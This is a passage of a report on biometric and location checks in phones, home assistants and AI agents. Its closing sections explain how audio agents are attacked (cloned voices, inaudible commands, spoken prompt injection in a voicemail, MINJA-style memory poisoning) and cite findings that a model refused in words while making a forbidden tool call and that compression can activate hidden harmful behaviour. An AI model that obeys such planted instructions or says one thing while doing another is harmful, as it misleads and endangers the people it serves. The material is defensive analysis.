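The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that modern face recognition is highly accurate and that the weaker algorithms in NIST's tests are less likely to reach the market. There is good evidence that the algorithms have improved. Grother describes how two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Newer algorithms from Idemia and Paravision gave the pair scores that fewer than one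 in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

Homeland Security's test of matching selfies to ID photos also supports the industry's case. The more effective systems performed consistently across demographic groups and phones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*. Critics' best-known examples involve a different use of the technology, police searches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026. Police searches compare one image with those of many people, so they are more likely to produce a false match than a phone that checks for one owner.

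The claim holds up better for refusals than for false matches. Marmot shows that a commercial product can treat groups similarly, although it rejected one person in ten. On false matches, Grother asked whether the most accurate algorithm was unbiased and showed results for one that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. Its false match rate still reached about one in 150 for the worst-affected group of older women. The CloudWalk algorithm is six years old and the Innovatrics one is more than three, so the latest software may do better, but the buyer would need figures for each group to know.

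Weak products can still reach the market. Hedgehog, which GSA bought from a commercial vendor, rejected more than half of its genuine users. The document check may have been at fault rather than the face matching, but those users were locked out either way. Old software can also stay in use for years after better versions appear, which is why Grother lists legacy algorithms as a risk.

### Fallback routes and appeals

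A service enrolling a million people would wrongly turn away about 105,000 at the first attempt with the best product in the GSA study, and 531,000 with Hedgehog. A fallback route therefore has to handle a large share of the public, which an office with a few appointments a week couldn't do. Fatima and colleagues point out that the usual alternatives are either less convenient, such as a visit in person, or easier to defraud, such as a form that asks for a name, birth date and Social Security number.

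A fallback can disappear quickly, as it did at the US Social Security Administration. In early 2025 the agency stopped accepting phone verification for many services and told people to verify online or visit an office, while it was closing offices, according to Oommen and Sharma. It later exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare from the office visit requirement. In 35 states, more than a tenth of older people would have to travel over 45 miles to the nearest office.

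An office visit may not help much either. Interviewees described office terminals with no braille or raised buttons, so a companion had to read out the screen and the blind person had to say their Social Security number aloud in a waiting room, where others could hear it. Phone calls are easier for many blind people, but voice cloning makes them a worse way to prove identity. Oommen and Sharma cite an earlier survey of 325 blind and low-vision people that found fingerprints were the most accessible and trusted login method, so a fingerprint reader may be the better alternative on phones that have one.

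An appeal has to offer more than a second look at the same photographs, such as a chance to submit a fresh photo taken in good light or to show the ID document on a video call. Grother reports that algorithms are far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially people who are tired, hurried or untrained. A reviewer at a delivery company who sees two pictures of a stranger and the word "mismatch" may just agree with the software.

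Manjang complained partly about this process. Baroness Falkner, who chaired the EHRC, said that nobody had told him his account was being deactivated or given him an effective way to challenge the technology. Warning him and letting him replace his stored photo would have taken Uber very little effort, whereas his legal claim took two and a half years.

### Duties under discrimination, privacy and AI law

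Manjang relied on Britain's Equality Act 2010, according to Pinsent Masons' *Uber case a reminder of dangers of potentially discriminatory AI*. Discrimination law suits this problem because it can cover a rule that applies to everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage without good justification. Discrimination is hard to prove, though, because a courier knows only about his own refusals and the company holds the refusal rates for other couriers.

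Privacy law mainly regulates how biometric data is collected and used. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans using biometric data to identify a person uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, and a worker who would lose his job for refusing a face scan has little freedom to refuse. A company that relies on consent therefore needs to offer a real alternative to the scan, so there are legal as well as practical reasons to provide a fallback.

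Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A company that relies on a contract or consent to make such decisions must let people obtain human intervention and contest the result. Permanently losing a courier account would probably count as serious enough, but one refused payment to a builder probably would not. Companies can avoid the article by having a person make the decision, but only if that person really considers it, so whether the article applies can depend on the quality of a review like Uber's.

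Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before they collect a fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face geometry. They must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, though a 2024 amendment stops them from claiming again for each repeated scan. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court ruled that Apple did not collect or possess face and fingerprint data that stayed on users' own devices. The act sets no limit on errors, so a company could comply with its consent rules and still wrongly refuse many customers.

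The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating accuracy, but it leaves out most sensor gates. Its list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The Act justifies the exclusion on the grounds that these one-to-one checks have a minor effect on people's rights compared with systems that can scan crowds without people's involvement. That reasoning suits phone unlocking but not checks that can end someone's job.

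A courier's case might still fall under a different entry on the list, which covers AI that decides whether to end a working relationship. High-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, human oversight and checking training data for bias. But a company could argue that its face check only reports a mismatch and that a separate process closes the account. If regulators accepted this, the requirements would apply to the process that closed the account, not to the software that failed to recognise the courier.

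## Location as a condition for phone permissions

Phones already use location to decide when to ask for a face, and asking less often would spare people some wrongful refusals. Apple's Stolen Device Protection, introduced in 2024, and Google's Identity Check, introduced in 2025, require a face or fingerprint for sensitive actions when a phone is away from its owner's usual places. At home, the passcode is enough. An attacker who falsifies the phone's location removes the extra check but still needs the passcode. A bigger weakness is that some of the people most likely to know the passcode live or work with the owner, so they are often near the phone in places where the extra check is off.

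### Thieves who know the passcode

Apple added Stolen Device Protection after the Wall Street Journal reported on thieves who learned a victim's passcode before taking the phone. *Stolen Device Protection may protect you from accessing your own device* (Fleishman, 2026) describes some who watched or filmed the owner typing the passcode in a bar, and others who drugged or threatened people. With the phone and passcode, a thief could open banking apps, reset the owner's Apple Account and lock the owner out of it, perhaps permanently.

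Nobody knows how often thieves watch someone type a passcode and then steal the phone. Apple (2025) calls it "much more rare" than the theft of a locked phone. Fleishman found no comprehensive police data and could not tell whether the victims numbered in the dozens or the thousands. But each victim can lose a great deal. In these thefts, a face or fingerprint is stronger proof of identity than a passcode because the thief can't copy it by watching.

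### What the two features protect

Stolen Device Protection has two levels. At the first, some actions need Face ID or Touch ID when the phone is away from familiar places, and the passcode isn't accepted instead. The second adds a delay for the most sensitive changes, so the owner must pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour and then pass another. Identity Check has only the first level. The table compares the two features using Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* and Google's *Protect your personal data against theft*.

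| Action away from usual places | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Use saved passwords or passkeys | Face or fingerprint | Face or fingerprint, except for passwords filled in by Chrome |
| Erase the phone | Face or fingerprint | Face or fingerprint |
| Set up a new device from this one | Face or fingerprint | Face or fingerprint |
| Change the phone's passcode or PIN | Two checks, an hour apart | Face or fingerprint |
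| Change the enrolled face or fingerprint | Two checks, an hour apart | Face or fingerprint |
| Change the Apple or Google account password | Two checks, an hour apart | Face or fingerprint |
| Turn off the feature itself | Two checks, an hour apart | Face, fingerprint or Google account login |
| Turn off phone tracking | Impossible while the feature is on | Face or fingerprint |

A passkey is a secret key, stored on a device or in a password manager, that is used to sign a login or approval. Protecting passkeys therefore protects many accounts besides Apple's or Google's.

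On an iPhone, the first level also covers using cards saved in Safari, transferring money from Apple Cash or Savings, viewing a virtual card number, applying for an Apple Card, opening a locked app, turning off Lost Mode and moving the phone's number to another device. The delay also applies to signing out of the Apple Account, changing its trusted devices or recovery contacts, resetting all settings and letting an organisation manage the phone. Apple blocks the protected account changes on its website so that people can't avoid the delay by making them there.

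On Android, Identity Check also covers adding or removing a Google account, viewing the list of trusted places, turning off other theft protections and opening developer settings. Google later extended it to every app that uses Android's standard face and fingerprint prompt, including banking apps, according to *New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates* (Stanetsky, Ferracioli and colleagues, 2026). Those apps could previously accept the phone's PIN instead, but Android Authority's *Google is expanding a key anti-theft feature* (2025) reported that the extension removes this option outside trusted places.

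Both features still let a thief with the passcode make some payments. Apple accepts the passcode for Apple Pay purchases anywhere, and Google accepts a PIN when apps or Chrome fill in saved payment details. A thief who couldn't transfer the builder's $900 from the owner's Apple Cash might still be able to spend $900 in a shop. Neither feature would protect an AI agent's purchases if they used a payment method that accepts the passcode.

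The hour's delay adds little protection against an ordinary thief, who can't pass the first check to start the countdown without the owner's face. It matters when someone forces the owner to look at the phone, or fools the sensor once, because that person has to do it again an hour later. During that hour, the owner may be able to mark the phone as lost from another device. A drugged victim may not wake up in time, but the thief would have to stay with the victim for an hour, which Fleishman believes is rare.

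### Who has the protection switched on

Stolen Device Protection helps only if it was on before the theft. *iOS 26.4* (2026), a blog post about a test version of Apple's software, notes that owners originally had to turn it on themselves. 9to5Mac's *Stolen Device Protection now enabled by default for enterprise devices* reports that iOS 26.4 turned it on for ordinary users in 2026. According to an Apple page for businesses quoted in the article, the next update, iOS 26.4.1, automatically turns it on for devices that already have iOS 26.4.

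Fleishman found no confirmation from Apple that iOS 26.4 had turned the feature on for everyone, and suspected that some owners had agreed to it through a leading prompt. Apple says on its support page only that the feature "might be turned on by default". Most updated iPhones probably have it on now, but an owner would have to check to be sure.

Identity Check is still optional. Owners have to find it in the settings, enrol a face or fingerprint and list their trusted places, and it is available only on phones whose sensors meet Android's highest security class. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announced that Android 17 would turn on theft protections by default worldwide, but it named only two. Remote Lock lets an owner lock a phone from a web browser, and Theft Detection Lock locks the screen when the phone's sensors suggest that someone has snatched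 it. Neither stops a thief who knows the PIN from unlocking the phone again. The people least likely to explore security settings may therefore lack the Android protection designed to protect against such a thief.

### How a phone estimates its location

Phones combine several signals. Navigation satellites broadcast the time and their own positions, and the phone calculates its distance from each satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive. Its own clock is slightly wrong, which shifts every distance by the same amount:

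measured distance = true distance + c × b

Here c is the speed of light and b is the error in the phone's clock. A clock error of one millionth of a second adds about 300 metres to each measured distance. The phone must solve for four unknowns, three for its position and one for b, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. Under an open sky the result is usually accurate to within several metres, but walls and roofs weaken the signals.

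Wi-Fi works better indoors. The phone reads the identifiers of nearby routers and looks them up in a database of where other phones have detected them. Cell towers work in a similar way, but each one covers a larger area, so the error may be hundreds of metres in a city and several kilometres in the countryside. An internet address is even less precise. It usually reveals the country and often the city, but a mobile network may route traffic through a distant city.

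An iPhone learns familiar locations from where its owner spends time, while Android owners choose their own trusted places. The iPhone's method requires Significant Locations, a private record of those places, to be on. It takes the owner no effort, but its mistakes are hard to inspect because the phone displays only a few recent entries and a total. Fleishman's iPhone had recorded a 7-Eleven he had parked near once as significant, yet several times it treated his home, where he also works, as unfamiliar. The 7-Eleven may not have counted as familiar for Stolen Device Protection, because Apple describes familiar locations as places where the owner regularly uses the phone.

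### Which signals attackers can falsify

The public evidence that location can be faked is strongest for internet addresses and satellite positioning. Millions of people change their apparent internet address every day with a virtual private network (VPN), which passes their traffic through a computer elsewhere. An internet address is therefore weak evidence of location for any access check, including those that limit who can use AI models with advanced hacking skills.

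Civilian satellite navigation signals are faint enough for jamming to drown them out, which leaves a receiver with no position. Their format is also public, so an attacker can imitate them and make the receiver calculate a false position, which is called spoofing. Airlines flying near war zones have reported both. In 2013, a University of Texas team used false GPS signals to lead a yacht off course, with its owner's permission, while its instruments showed it on track.

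The evidence for Wi-Fi spoofing comes mainly from experiments. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported in 2009 that they had made iPhones display false locations by imitating routers. Apple has since changed how iPhones find their location, so the result is a reason for caution about Wi-Fi positioning but doesn't show how vulnerable today's phones are. Criminals have used fake cell towers to send scam texts, which proves that phones will connect to such towers, but there is less evidence that the towers can change a phone's estimated location.

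These methods deceive a working receiver, much as a presentation attack deceives a working camera. Software on the phone can also supply a false position directly, which is the equivalent of an injection attack. Players of location-based games have used such software to appear in distant cities. Android includes a setting that does this so developers can test their apps. Outside the owner's trusted places, Identity Check requires a face or fingerprint to open the developer settings, so a thief there can't easily use this setting.

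None of this shows how often a thief could fool Stolen Device Protection or Identity Check. The thief would have to know one of the owner's usual places, imitate its signals well enough and also have the passcode. Someone who steals phones in bars would find it easier to spend money through Apple Pay.

### When the thief is already in a familiar place

An attacker doesn't need to fake the phone's location if the phone is at the owner's home. In a familiar place, an iPhone with the default setting accepts the passcode as usual and imposes no delay. A housemate, a relative or a violent partner may have seen the owner type that passcode many times. Some of the thefts Fleishman describes began with thieves drugging people in their homes. A colleague at work has similar access, and a bar could become a familiar place if the owner often uses the phone there.

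Apple warns that the delay may also end early when the phone detects that it has arrived at a familiar location, and F-Secure, a security company that tested the feature, noted the same. This is convenient for an owner on the way home, but the phone's arrival doesn't show who brought it there.

Apple offers a setting called "Always", which applies the face checks and the delay everywhere. Apple's *Use Stolen Device Protection on your iPhone* describes this setting as adding protection at home and at work. The setting is the better choice for anyone who fears someone they live with. In Android 17, Google is adding a rule that once an owner marks a phone as lost, unlocking it will require a face or fingerprint as well as the PIN. This rule relies on the owner's report instead of the phone's location, so it helps only after the owner has noticed the theft.

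The "Always" setting is harder on people whose faces or fingerprints the phone can't read. With the default setting, they can go home and use the passcode instead, though that is little help to someone on a month-long trip. With "Always", they can't substitute the passcode even at home. When away from home, Android owners can turn off Identity Check with their Google account password, plus a second proof if they have set one up, but they need an internet connection.

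Legitimate owners also face delays when their phone doesn't recognise their location. USNH's *Mobile*, a guide from a university IT department, warns that its walk-in help desk can't properly troubleshoot an iPhone until the hour has passed. Apple warns that a replacement iPhone can take time to recognise familiar places, so someone who has just bought one may face the same delay at home.

### Why a wrong location costs more when it loosens a rule

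Location can tighten a rule by adding a check in unfamiliar places, or loosen one by removing a check in familiar places. Stolen Device Protection and Identity Check tighten the ordinary passcode rule. Google also sometimes tightens sign-in by asking for an extra code when the location is unusual, according to its *Confirm your identity using your Pixel phone*.

Android's Extend Unlock can keep a phone unlocked for longer in a trusted place, according to *Set up Trusted places on your Android device*. If a stolen phone wrongly registers as being at home, the thief may not need a passcode.

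An invented example shows the difference. Let p be the chance that a thief knows the passcode, and q the chance that the phone registers as being in a familiar place when the thief tries to use it. Assume that the two are independent and that the thief can never pass a face check. Under a tightening rule, which requires a face in unfamiliar places and a passcode in familiar ones, the thief's chance of success is:

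p × q

Under a loosening rule, which requires a passcode in unfamiliar places and nothing in familiar ones, it is:

q + (1 − q) × p

Suppose that one thief in ten knows the passcode. The table gives the share of thieves who succeed.

| Rule | q = 0% | q = 5% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passcode everywhere | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Tightening | 0% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Loosening | 10% | 14.5% | 100% |

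Even if the location is always wrong, the tightening rule is no worse than a passcode alone, but the loosening rule lets every thief in. The loosening rule is never better than a passcode alone, even when the location is right. Extend Unlock is less permissive than the loosening rule because it only keeps an already unlocked phone open for longer.

The 0.5% figure is too low if the people who use the phone at home are also the ones who know the passcode. If 80% of them know it, the tightening rule lets in 4% of thieves, eight times as many. The location reading is correct in every case, so better location technology would not reduce that number.

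The opposite error, in which a phone at home registers as being elsewhere, inconveniences the owner more when the rule tightens security away from home than when it loosens security at home. With Extend Unlock, the owner has to unlock the phone again, while with Stolen Device Protection, the owner may have to wait an hour to change a password. Some owners will respond by turning the protection off or adding more trusted places.

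On Android, Identity Check and Extend Unlock can use the same list of trusted places, so adding a place can affect both. Make Tech Easier's *Protect Your Android Phone With Identity Check* suggests adding frequently visited addresses to avoid the face checks, and directs readers to the Extend Unlock menu to do it. An owner who adds a favourite café loses Identity Check's protection there, among strangers. If Extend Unlock also uses trusted places, the phone may stay unlocked for longer there too.

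The same choice arises with an agent that pays bills. A company could let the agent pay the builder's $900 bill without approval whenever the owner's phone is at home, which would make location a substitute for consent. It would be safer to require approval everywhere and add a face check when the phone is somewhere unfamiliar. Even then, the location check shows only where the phone is. The agent may be running on a server in another country, and the owner may have gone out and left the phone at home.

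### A drone's permitted area

Location matters more directly when an agent controls something that moves. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe a system that keeps an agent's language model separate from the software that carries out its actions. Before each action, an execution gate makes three checks:

t ∈ S

I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c)

C(t, p, u) = allow

The first check confirms that the tool t, such as a navigation command, is on the list S of tools the agent may use. The second compares the action's impact, I, with two ceilings, σ for the current task and c for that tool. Reading data has an impact of 0, changing it 1 and deleting it 2. In the third check, C, an outside service allows or refuses the action based on the tool, its settings p and the user u. The language model takes no part in these checks.

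A drone's boundaries belong in the third check, because a general-purpose agent system has no information about local airspace. In Guerin and Guerin's example, the agent asks to navigate to zone 3, and an external service rejects the request because the zone is outside authorised airspace. If the service doesn't respond, the gate blocks the action. This is a tightening rule, because the service can block a flight but can't give the agent a tool that the first check excludes.

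The service in the example checks the zone in the request, not the drone's actual position. Wind or a false satellite signal could carry a drone with permission for zone 2 into zone 3, and the gate would not detect it. Enforcing a real boundary would also require checking the drone's position repeatedly during the flight, preferably with a second source such as a camera or radar. Guerin and Guerin tested their system on research and computing questions, not on drones, so their results don't show how well it would enforce a boundary.

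The paper's claim that an attacker who controls one part of the gate can't defeat all of it is true of the tools, but not of where the drone flies. An attacker who took over the outside service still couldn't make the agent use a tool that isn't on its list. But if the drone already has permission to fly, that service is the only check on where it goes, and the attacker could approve any zone.

Refusing by default also affects drones differently from payments. A payment can wait until the service is working again, but a drone that loses contact with the service mid-flight still has to land. If every navigation command needs fresh permission, the gate could block the command to fly home, so the operator needs to arrange a safe return or landing before take-off.

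## Speaker recognition in home assistants and audio agents

Home assistants recognise voices, and sometimes faces, to decide whose calendar to read aloud or whose shopping order to accept. Google and Amazon present this mainly as a convenience, and Google warns that its face recognition is not a security feature. But home assistants can now send emails, buy things and search recordings from cameras in the home, so mistaking one person for another can cause harm. Researchers have studied copied voices, confusion between speakers and overheard instructions, but have rarely tested whether these problems lead an agent to take a harmful action.

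### Environment roles in the Aware Home

The idea of using a home's sensors to control what people may do there is at least 25 years old. Researchers at Georgia Tech built a house called the Aware Home, with sensors that tracked its residents and their activities. Covington, Long and colleagues (2001) designed access rules for it in *Securing Context-Aware Applications Using Environment Roles*. They started from role-based access control, which gives permissions to roles such as "parent" or "child" instead of to named people. They added environment roles, conditions such as "weekday" or "in the kitchen" that the system turns on and off as the time and sensor readings change.

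Each rule combines a permission p, a person's role r and a set E of environment roles. The system grants a request for p if all of the following are true:

(p, r, E) ∈ PA

r ∈ A

E ⊆ B

Here PA is the household's list of rules, A is the set of roles active for the person asking, and B is the set of environment roles active at that moment. One example rule lets children use the intercom only on weekdays and only while in the kitchen. If a child called Alice asks to use it from the kitchen on a Wednesday, the system allows it, but if she asks from her bedroom, the system denies the request because B doesn't include "in the kitchen".

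Software can check some conditions much more easily than others. It needs only a clock to tell whether a babysitter is within her working hours of 3 p.m. to 6:30 p.m., but it has to use noise levels and activity sensors to infer whether a mother is too busy to take an intercom call.

Conditions can also change after the check. The system could test them again at every request, or it could keep a role active for a fixed time, which takes less computing. With a fixed time, the role could stay active after somebody leaves home unexpectedly, so Covington and colleagues wanted the system to detect the departure and end the role early.

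They also imagined the house acting without anyone asking. If an elderly resident fell, the sensors would detect it, and the system would request medical help and approve its own request. Refusing by default is usually the safe choice for a payment, but here it could leave an injured person on the floor.

Covington and colleagues encrypted the data that passed between the system's parts and gave each part a certificate, so an intruder on the home network would struggle to pose as the kitchen sensor. But they assumed that the sensors were secure. The house located residents by active badges, small transmitters that people carry and that show only their own location. If Alice left her badge in the kitchen, the system might let her use the intercom from her bedroom, even though every message it received was authentic.

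By 2014, researchers were treating deliberately altered surroundings as a threat. *World-Driven Access Control for Continuous Sensing*, by Roesner, Molnar and colleagues, presents a system in which places and objects signal what a wearable camera's apps may record. For example, a locker room could broadcast a ban on filming. Roesner and colleagues recognised that criminals might plant a false ban to turn off nearby cameras, and that others might try to cancel a real one. They therefore used certificates to authenticate the policies and let the camera's user, but not its apps, override them.

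### What a recognised voice unlocks in Gemini for Home

Gemini for Home replaces Google Assistant on Google's speakers and displays. Its speaker recognition feature, Voice Match, can learn the voices of up to six people in a home. The table shows what the assistant offers when Voice Match and personal results are on. It combines Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays* and *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*.

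| Request | Recognised adult | Unrecognised voice |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Calendar or Photos | That person's own results | No personal results |
| Search of camera recordings, with a paid plan | Allowed | Allowed if the household's manager permits it |
| Music | That person's default service | The default service of whoever set up Voice Match first |
| Answers on sensitive topics | Unfiltered by default | Filtered by default |

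The camera search deserves the most care. Google suggests questions such as "What happened in my home today?", and an update lets users ask when the nanny came home (Google, 2026). The answers could reveal the household's routine to a burglar or a controlling partner. A manager who opens the search to guests and children, perhaps so a child can ask about the dog, opens it to everyone in the room.

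Owners can also allow access to private information without a voice check. Turning off Voice Match turns off personal results, but the owner can turn them back on without Voice Match, and anyone who speaks to the device can then hear them. Even with Voice Match on, a smart display with personal results enabled may show upcoming calendar events unprompted, and Google warns that anyone nearby can see or act on them. A separate setting prevents this.

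Door locks have had stronger protection than calendars. Owners of Nuki smart locks had to set a security code before they could unlock a door through Google Home. Nuki now tells customers that voice commands don't work, because of the switch to Gemini and a limitation involving the required PIN. Losing voice commands is inconvenient, but requiring a PIN is sensible because it prevents someone from opening the door with a copied voice alone. Owners who speak the code aloud still have to make sure nobody overhears it.

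### Voices, faces and nearby phones in Alexa+

Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant, can make restaurant reservations and buy goods on a person's behalf, according to Amazon's *About Alexa+*. Amazon also advertises that users can write and send emails entirely by voice. Amazon says Alexa+ has tens of millions of users.

According to Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?*, people whose voices Alexa recognises can send and receive their own messages, hear their own schedules and create personal reminders. Households can also limit shopping so that only recognised members can place orders. This voice check on the agent's purchases would stop a visiting child from ordering toys, but not a teenager whose voice is enrolled.

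Alexa can also use faces and phones to recognise people. Amazon's *What Is Visual ID on Echo Show?* describes optional face recognition that runs on the device and brings up a person's calendar and reminders. Amazon's *What Are Alexa Profiles?* describes phone ID, which helps Alexa recognise people when their phones are near the speaker. A nearby phone, like an active badge, doesn't prove that its owner is there.

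Recognition can now start an action without a spoken request, as in the Aware Home. Amazon's *What Is Personal Presence Detection with Alexa+?* gives the example of lights that come on when Alexa recognises somebody entering a room. In May 2026, Google began letting people describe an event in ordinary words and have their cameras watch for it. One of Google's examples is "Luke gets out of car", which requires its familiar-face feature. If that event turns on the porch light and the camera mistakes a neighbour for Luke, the light comes on for the wrong person. The mistake would matter far more if the event controlled something that protects the house, such as an alarm.

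### Google's warnings about similar voices and faces

On an older help page, Google warned that someone with a similar voice might be able to send an email from the owner's account or view the owner's calendar, and advised anyone uncomfortable with this to turn off personal results. The technology site GearBrain quoted a version of the warning that also included "making a payment". Google's current instructions for setting up Voice Match and personal results in Gemini for Home omit the warning. Recognition may have improved since then, but the omission isn't evidence of that, and the instructions include no error rates.

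Google still warns about faces, and more bluntly. It states that Face Match on its Nest Hub Max display "is not a security feature", that the device may accept a photograph of the owner, and that it may confuse household members who look very similar. A recognised face mainly brings up calendar events, music suggestions and news, so a simple check may be good enough for that, but it would be a poor basis for approving the builder's $900.

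A home assistant also has a harder task than a bank's phone line. A bank compares a caller with one customer's voiceprint, but nobody in a kitchen states their name first, so the assistant has to compare each voice with everyone enrolled. Suppose the chance of a false match with any one enrolled voice is 1%, and that the comparisons are independent. With six people enrolled, a visitor's chance of matching at least one of them is:

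1 − 0.99⁶ = 0.059, or 5.9%

Relatives make this worse because they often share an accent, may have similar voices, and are the people most likely to be in the room.

A strict voice recognition threshold for emails and purchases would cause little trouble, because an owner who is wrongly refused can usually ask again or look at a phone. According to Google's *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match*, the device treats a request as a guest's if Voice Match doesn't recognise the voice.

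Google has also changed where it keeps the voice models. According to the instructions for Google Assistant, models are stored only on the owner's devices. The devices send them to Google for each comparison, and Google then deletes its copy. Under the newer account-wide version, Google stores active models in the user's account as well as on devices, and inactive ones expire after 12 months. This is convenient for people with several devices, but it creates another store of data that they can't replace if someone steals it.

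### Copied voices and hidden commands

An audio agent is an AI agent that uses a model to process speech or other sounds. In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways such an agent can give a sound too much authority, each of which needs a different defence. The agent may accept an imitation of someone's voice, attribute speech to the wrong person in the room, or treat something it overheard as an instruction.

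Cloned voices often pass the voice comparison on bank phone lines, and home assistants face the same problem. Someone who successfully imitated another person's voice in a home could reach that person's private information or use their permissions. The survey lists several defences, including altering recordings so that they are harder to clone, marking synthetic speech so that software can detect it, and testing whether the speaker is physically present. Marking doesn't stop a criminal who chooses cloning software that adds no mark. Presence tests are more promising in a home than on a phone line because the company controls the microphones, although some of them need special hardware.

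In earlier experiments, researchers got commands into voice assistants without imitating anyone's voice. They used ultrasound, vibrations in solid objects and light, none of which a person nearby would hear as ordinary speech. Success depended heavily on the device and the conditions. Some defences check for the traces that these signals leave in a microphone's output, and one compares how loud a sound is at several microphones. Wang and colleagues doubt that such defences would work reliably against new kinds of attack.

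### Speech from the wrong person in the room

An agent can confuse speakers even when nobody is attacking it. For example, an owner might dictate an email to her builder while her husband, on the phone to his sister, says "tell him we'll pay the full amount". If the agent adds those words to the email, the builder receives a promise that the owner never made.

SH-Bench, a 2026 benchmark covered in the survey, tests "selective hearing", which is whether a model can follow the intended speaker and complete the task without revealing what bystanders said. Its creators also trained models to withhold answers about bystanders while understanding the main speaker. Wang and colleagues point out that this reduces accidental use of other people's speech but doesn't establish who the main speaker is or what that person is allowed to do. A model could therefore treat a burglar standing close to the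 microphone as the intended speaker.

VoxPrivacy, also from 2026, tests whether a model keeps one person's information from another. If the owner mentions a hospital appointment on Monday and a visitor asks about the owner's week on Tuesday, the model has to take into account who is asking. VoxPrivacy found failures in conditional decisions, where the right answer depends on the speaker, and in proactive ones, where the model has to infer that something is private without being told. These failures can occur even if the software identifies both people correctly.

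Wang and colleagues describe the kinds of failure the benchmarks found but not how often each occurred, so the survey can't show whether a household should expect such a leak every week or once in several years.

### Overheard speech treated as an instruction

An agent may also hear speech that it should process but not obey. For example, an owner might ask it to summarise a voicemail in which the caller says to forward the owner's messages to another address. The agent should report the caller's instruction, not follow it. Such an instruction is the spoken counterpart of prompt injection in written documents. Recognising the owner's voice doesn't prevent this attack, because the owner did ask for the summary.

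Wang and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which instructions in audio misled some models more easily than others, and the position of the instruction in the recording also mattered. A good result for one model on one type of recording is therefore weak evidence of how another model will perform.

With the Continued Conversation setting on, Gemini for Home keeps listening for a few seconds after it answers. People don't have to repeat "Hey Google", but the device can overhear more speech. In April 2026, Google announced that the assistant could use context to ignore irrelevant speech, and in June that it had become better at ignoring background speech. Android Authority also reported an update that reduced accidental activations. These changes should help, but neither Google nor Android Authority gave figures for how often such errors still occur.

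Even a low error rate would produce occasional mistakes. In an invented household, the assistant answers ten questions a day. Somebody says something unrelated during a fifth of the listening periods that follow, and the assistant treats 2% of those remarks as commands:

10 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.04 mistakes a day

That is about one every 25 days. This rate would hardly matter for changing songs, but most people would not accept it for purchases.

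Defences built for written prompt injection may lack the information they need when the input is sound. Some train a model to separate trusted instructions from untrusted material, and others check that each action serves the user's original request. But many audio agents first turn speech into text, and "pay the builder $900" looks the same in a transcript whether it came from the owner, a television or a voicemail. The software therefore has to label the words with their source and keep that label until the agent decides whether to act. According to Wang and colleagues, existing controls on agents' actions rarely use this information.

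### Memories that outlast the conversation

If an agent remembers a remark, a mistake about who said it can affect what the agent does long afterwards. CarMem, a memory system for in-car assistants, stores people's preferences and uses them on later trips. In a shared car, the assistant might save a passenger's remark as the driver's preference and act on it weeks later. In a home, an agent might save a visitor's comment that "we always pay builders in advance" and then send the $900 before the work is done.

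Attacks on the memories of text-based agents have worked in experiments. In one, called MINJA, attackers had no direct access to an agent's memory and could only send the agent ordinary queries, but they still planted records that later steered its reasoning and actions. Researchers have rarely tried such attacks on audio agents, which could also store false records by accident if they confuse one speaker with another.

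One proposed defence records where each memory came from, separately from the agent's own summaries. The system then blocks a risky action if the agent relies on a memory from an untrusted source. Households would also need a way to delete a false memory and any later summary that repeats it. Wang and colleagues note that most memory defences were not designed for audio, so they may not record who spoke.

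### Few tests follow speech through to an action

The table summarises how Wang and colleagues describe the three benchmarks most relevant to a shared home.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tests actions taken through tools |
|---|---|---|
| SH-Bench | Following one speaker without revealing what bystanders said | No |
| VoxPrivacy | Keeping one speaker's information from another | No |
| Aegis | Whether simulated attacks make a voice agent leak data or act unsafely | Yes |

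Aegis comes closest to testing the whole sequence. It found that voice agents could exceed their permissions, break their rules and misuse resources. But the survey rates Aegis, SH-Bench and VoxPrivacy as only partially covering real acoustic conditions. Audio2Tool tests whether spoken requests in cars, homes and wearable devices lead to the correct tool call. Agents do much worse on it when requests have several parts or acoustic conditions are difficult. It measures accuracy, not whether agents refuse requests that the speaker had no right to make.

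Few studies of any kind start with a sound in a room and follow it to an action with serious consequences. Separate tests of each stage can't fill that gap. Suppose that 20% of fake commands pass an agent's speaker check, that it treats 50% as instructions, and that its final permission check allows 10%. If the stages fail independently, 1% of fake commands succeed:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01

But if the commands that pass the permission check also pass the other two stages, 10% succeed. Only a test of the complete system can show whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

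A test also has to record both what the agent says and what it does. The survey cites GAP, a study of text-based agents in which a model sometimes refused a harmful request in words while still making the forbidden tool call. A tester who checked only the reply would have counted that as a success. Wang and colleagues recommend recording each stage separately, from the sound the agent perceived to the action it carried out and the result.

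The system tested also has to be the one people will use. Companies often compress a model to fit on a speaker or in a car, and experiments have shown that compression can activate harmful behaviour hidden in the original. Some agents also switch between a model on the device and a larger one on a server. If the internet connection fails when someone asks to pay the builder, the smaller model may have to take over. Wang and colleagues argue that such a switch should never give the agent more authority or let it skip a confirmation, so the household might have to wait for the connection to return before making the payment.

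## ID and selfie checks for restricted AI models

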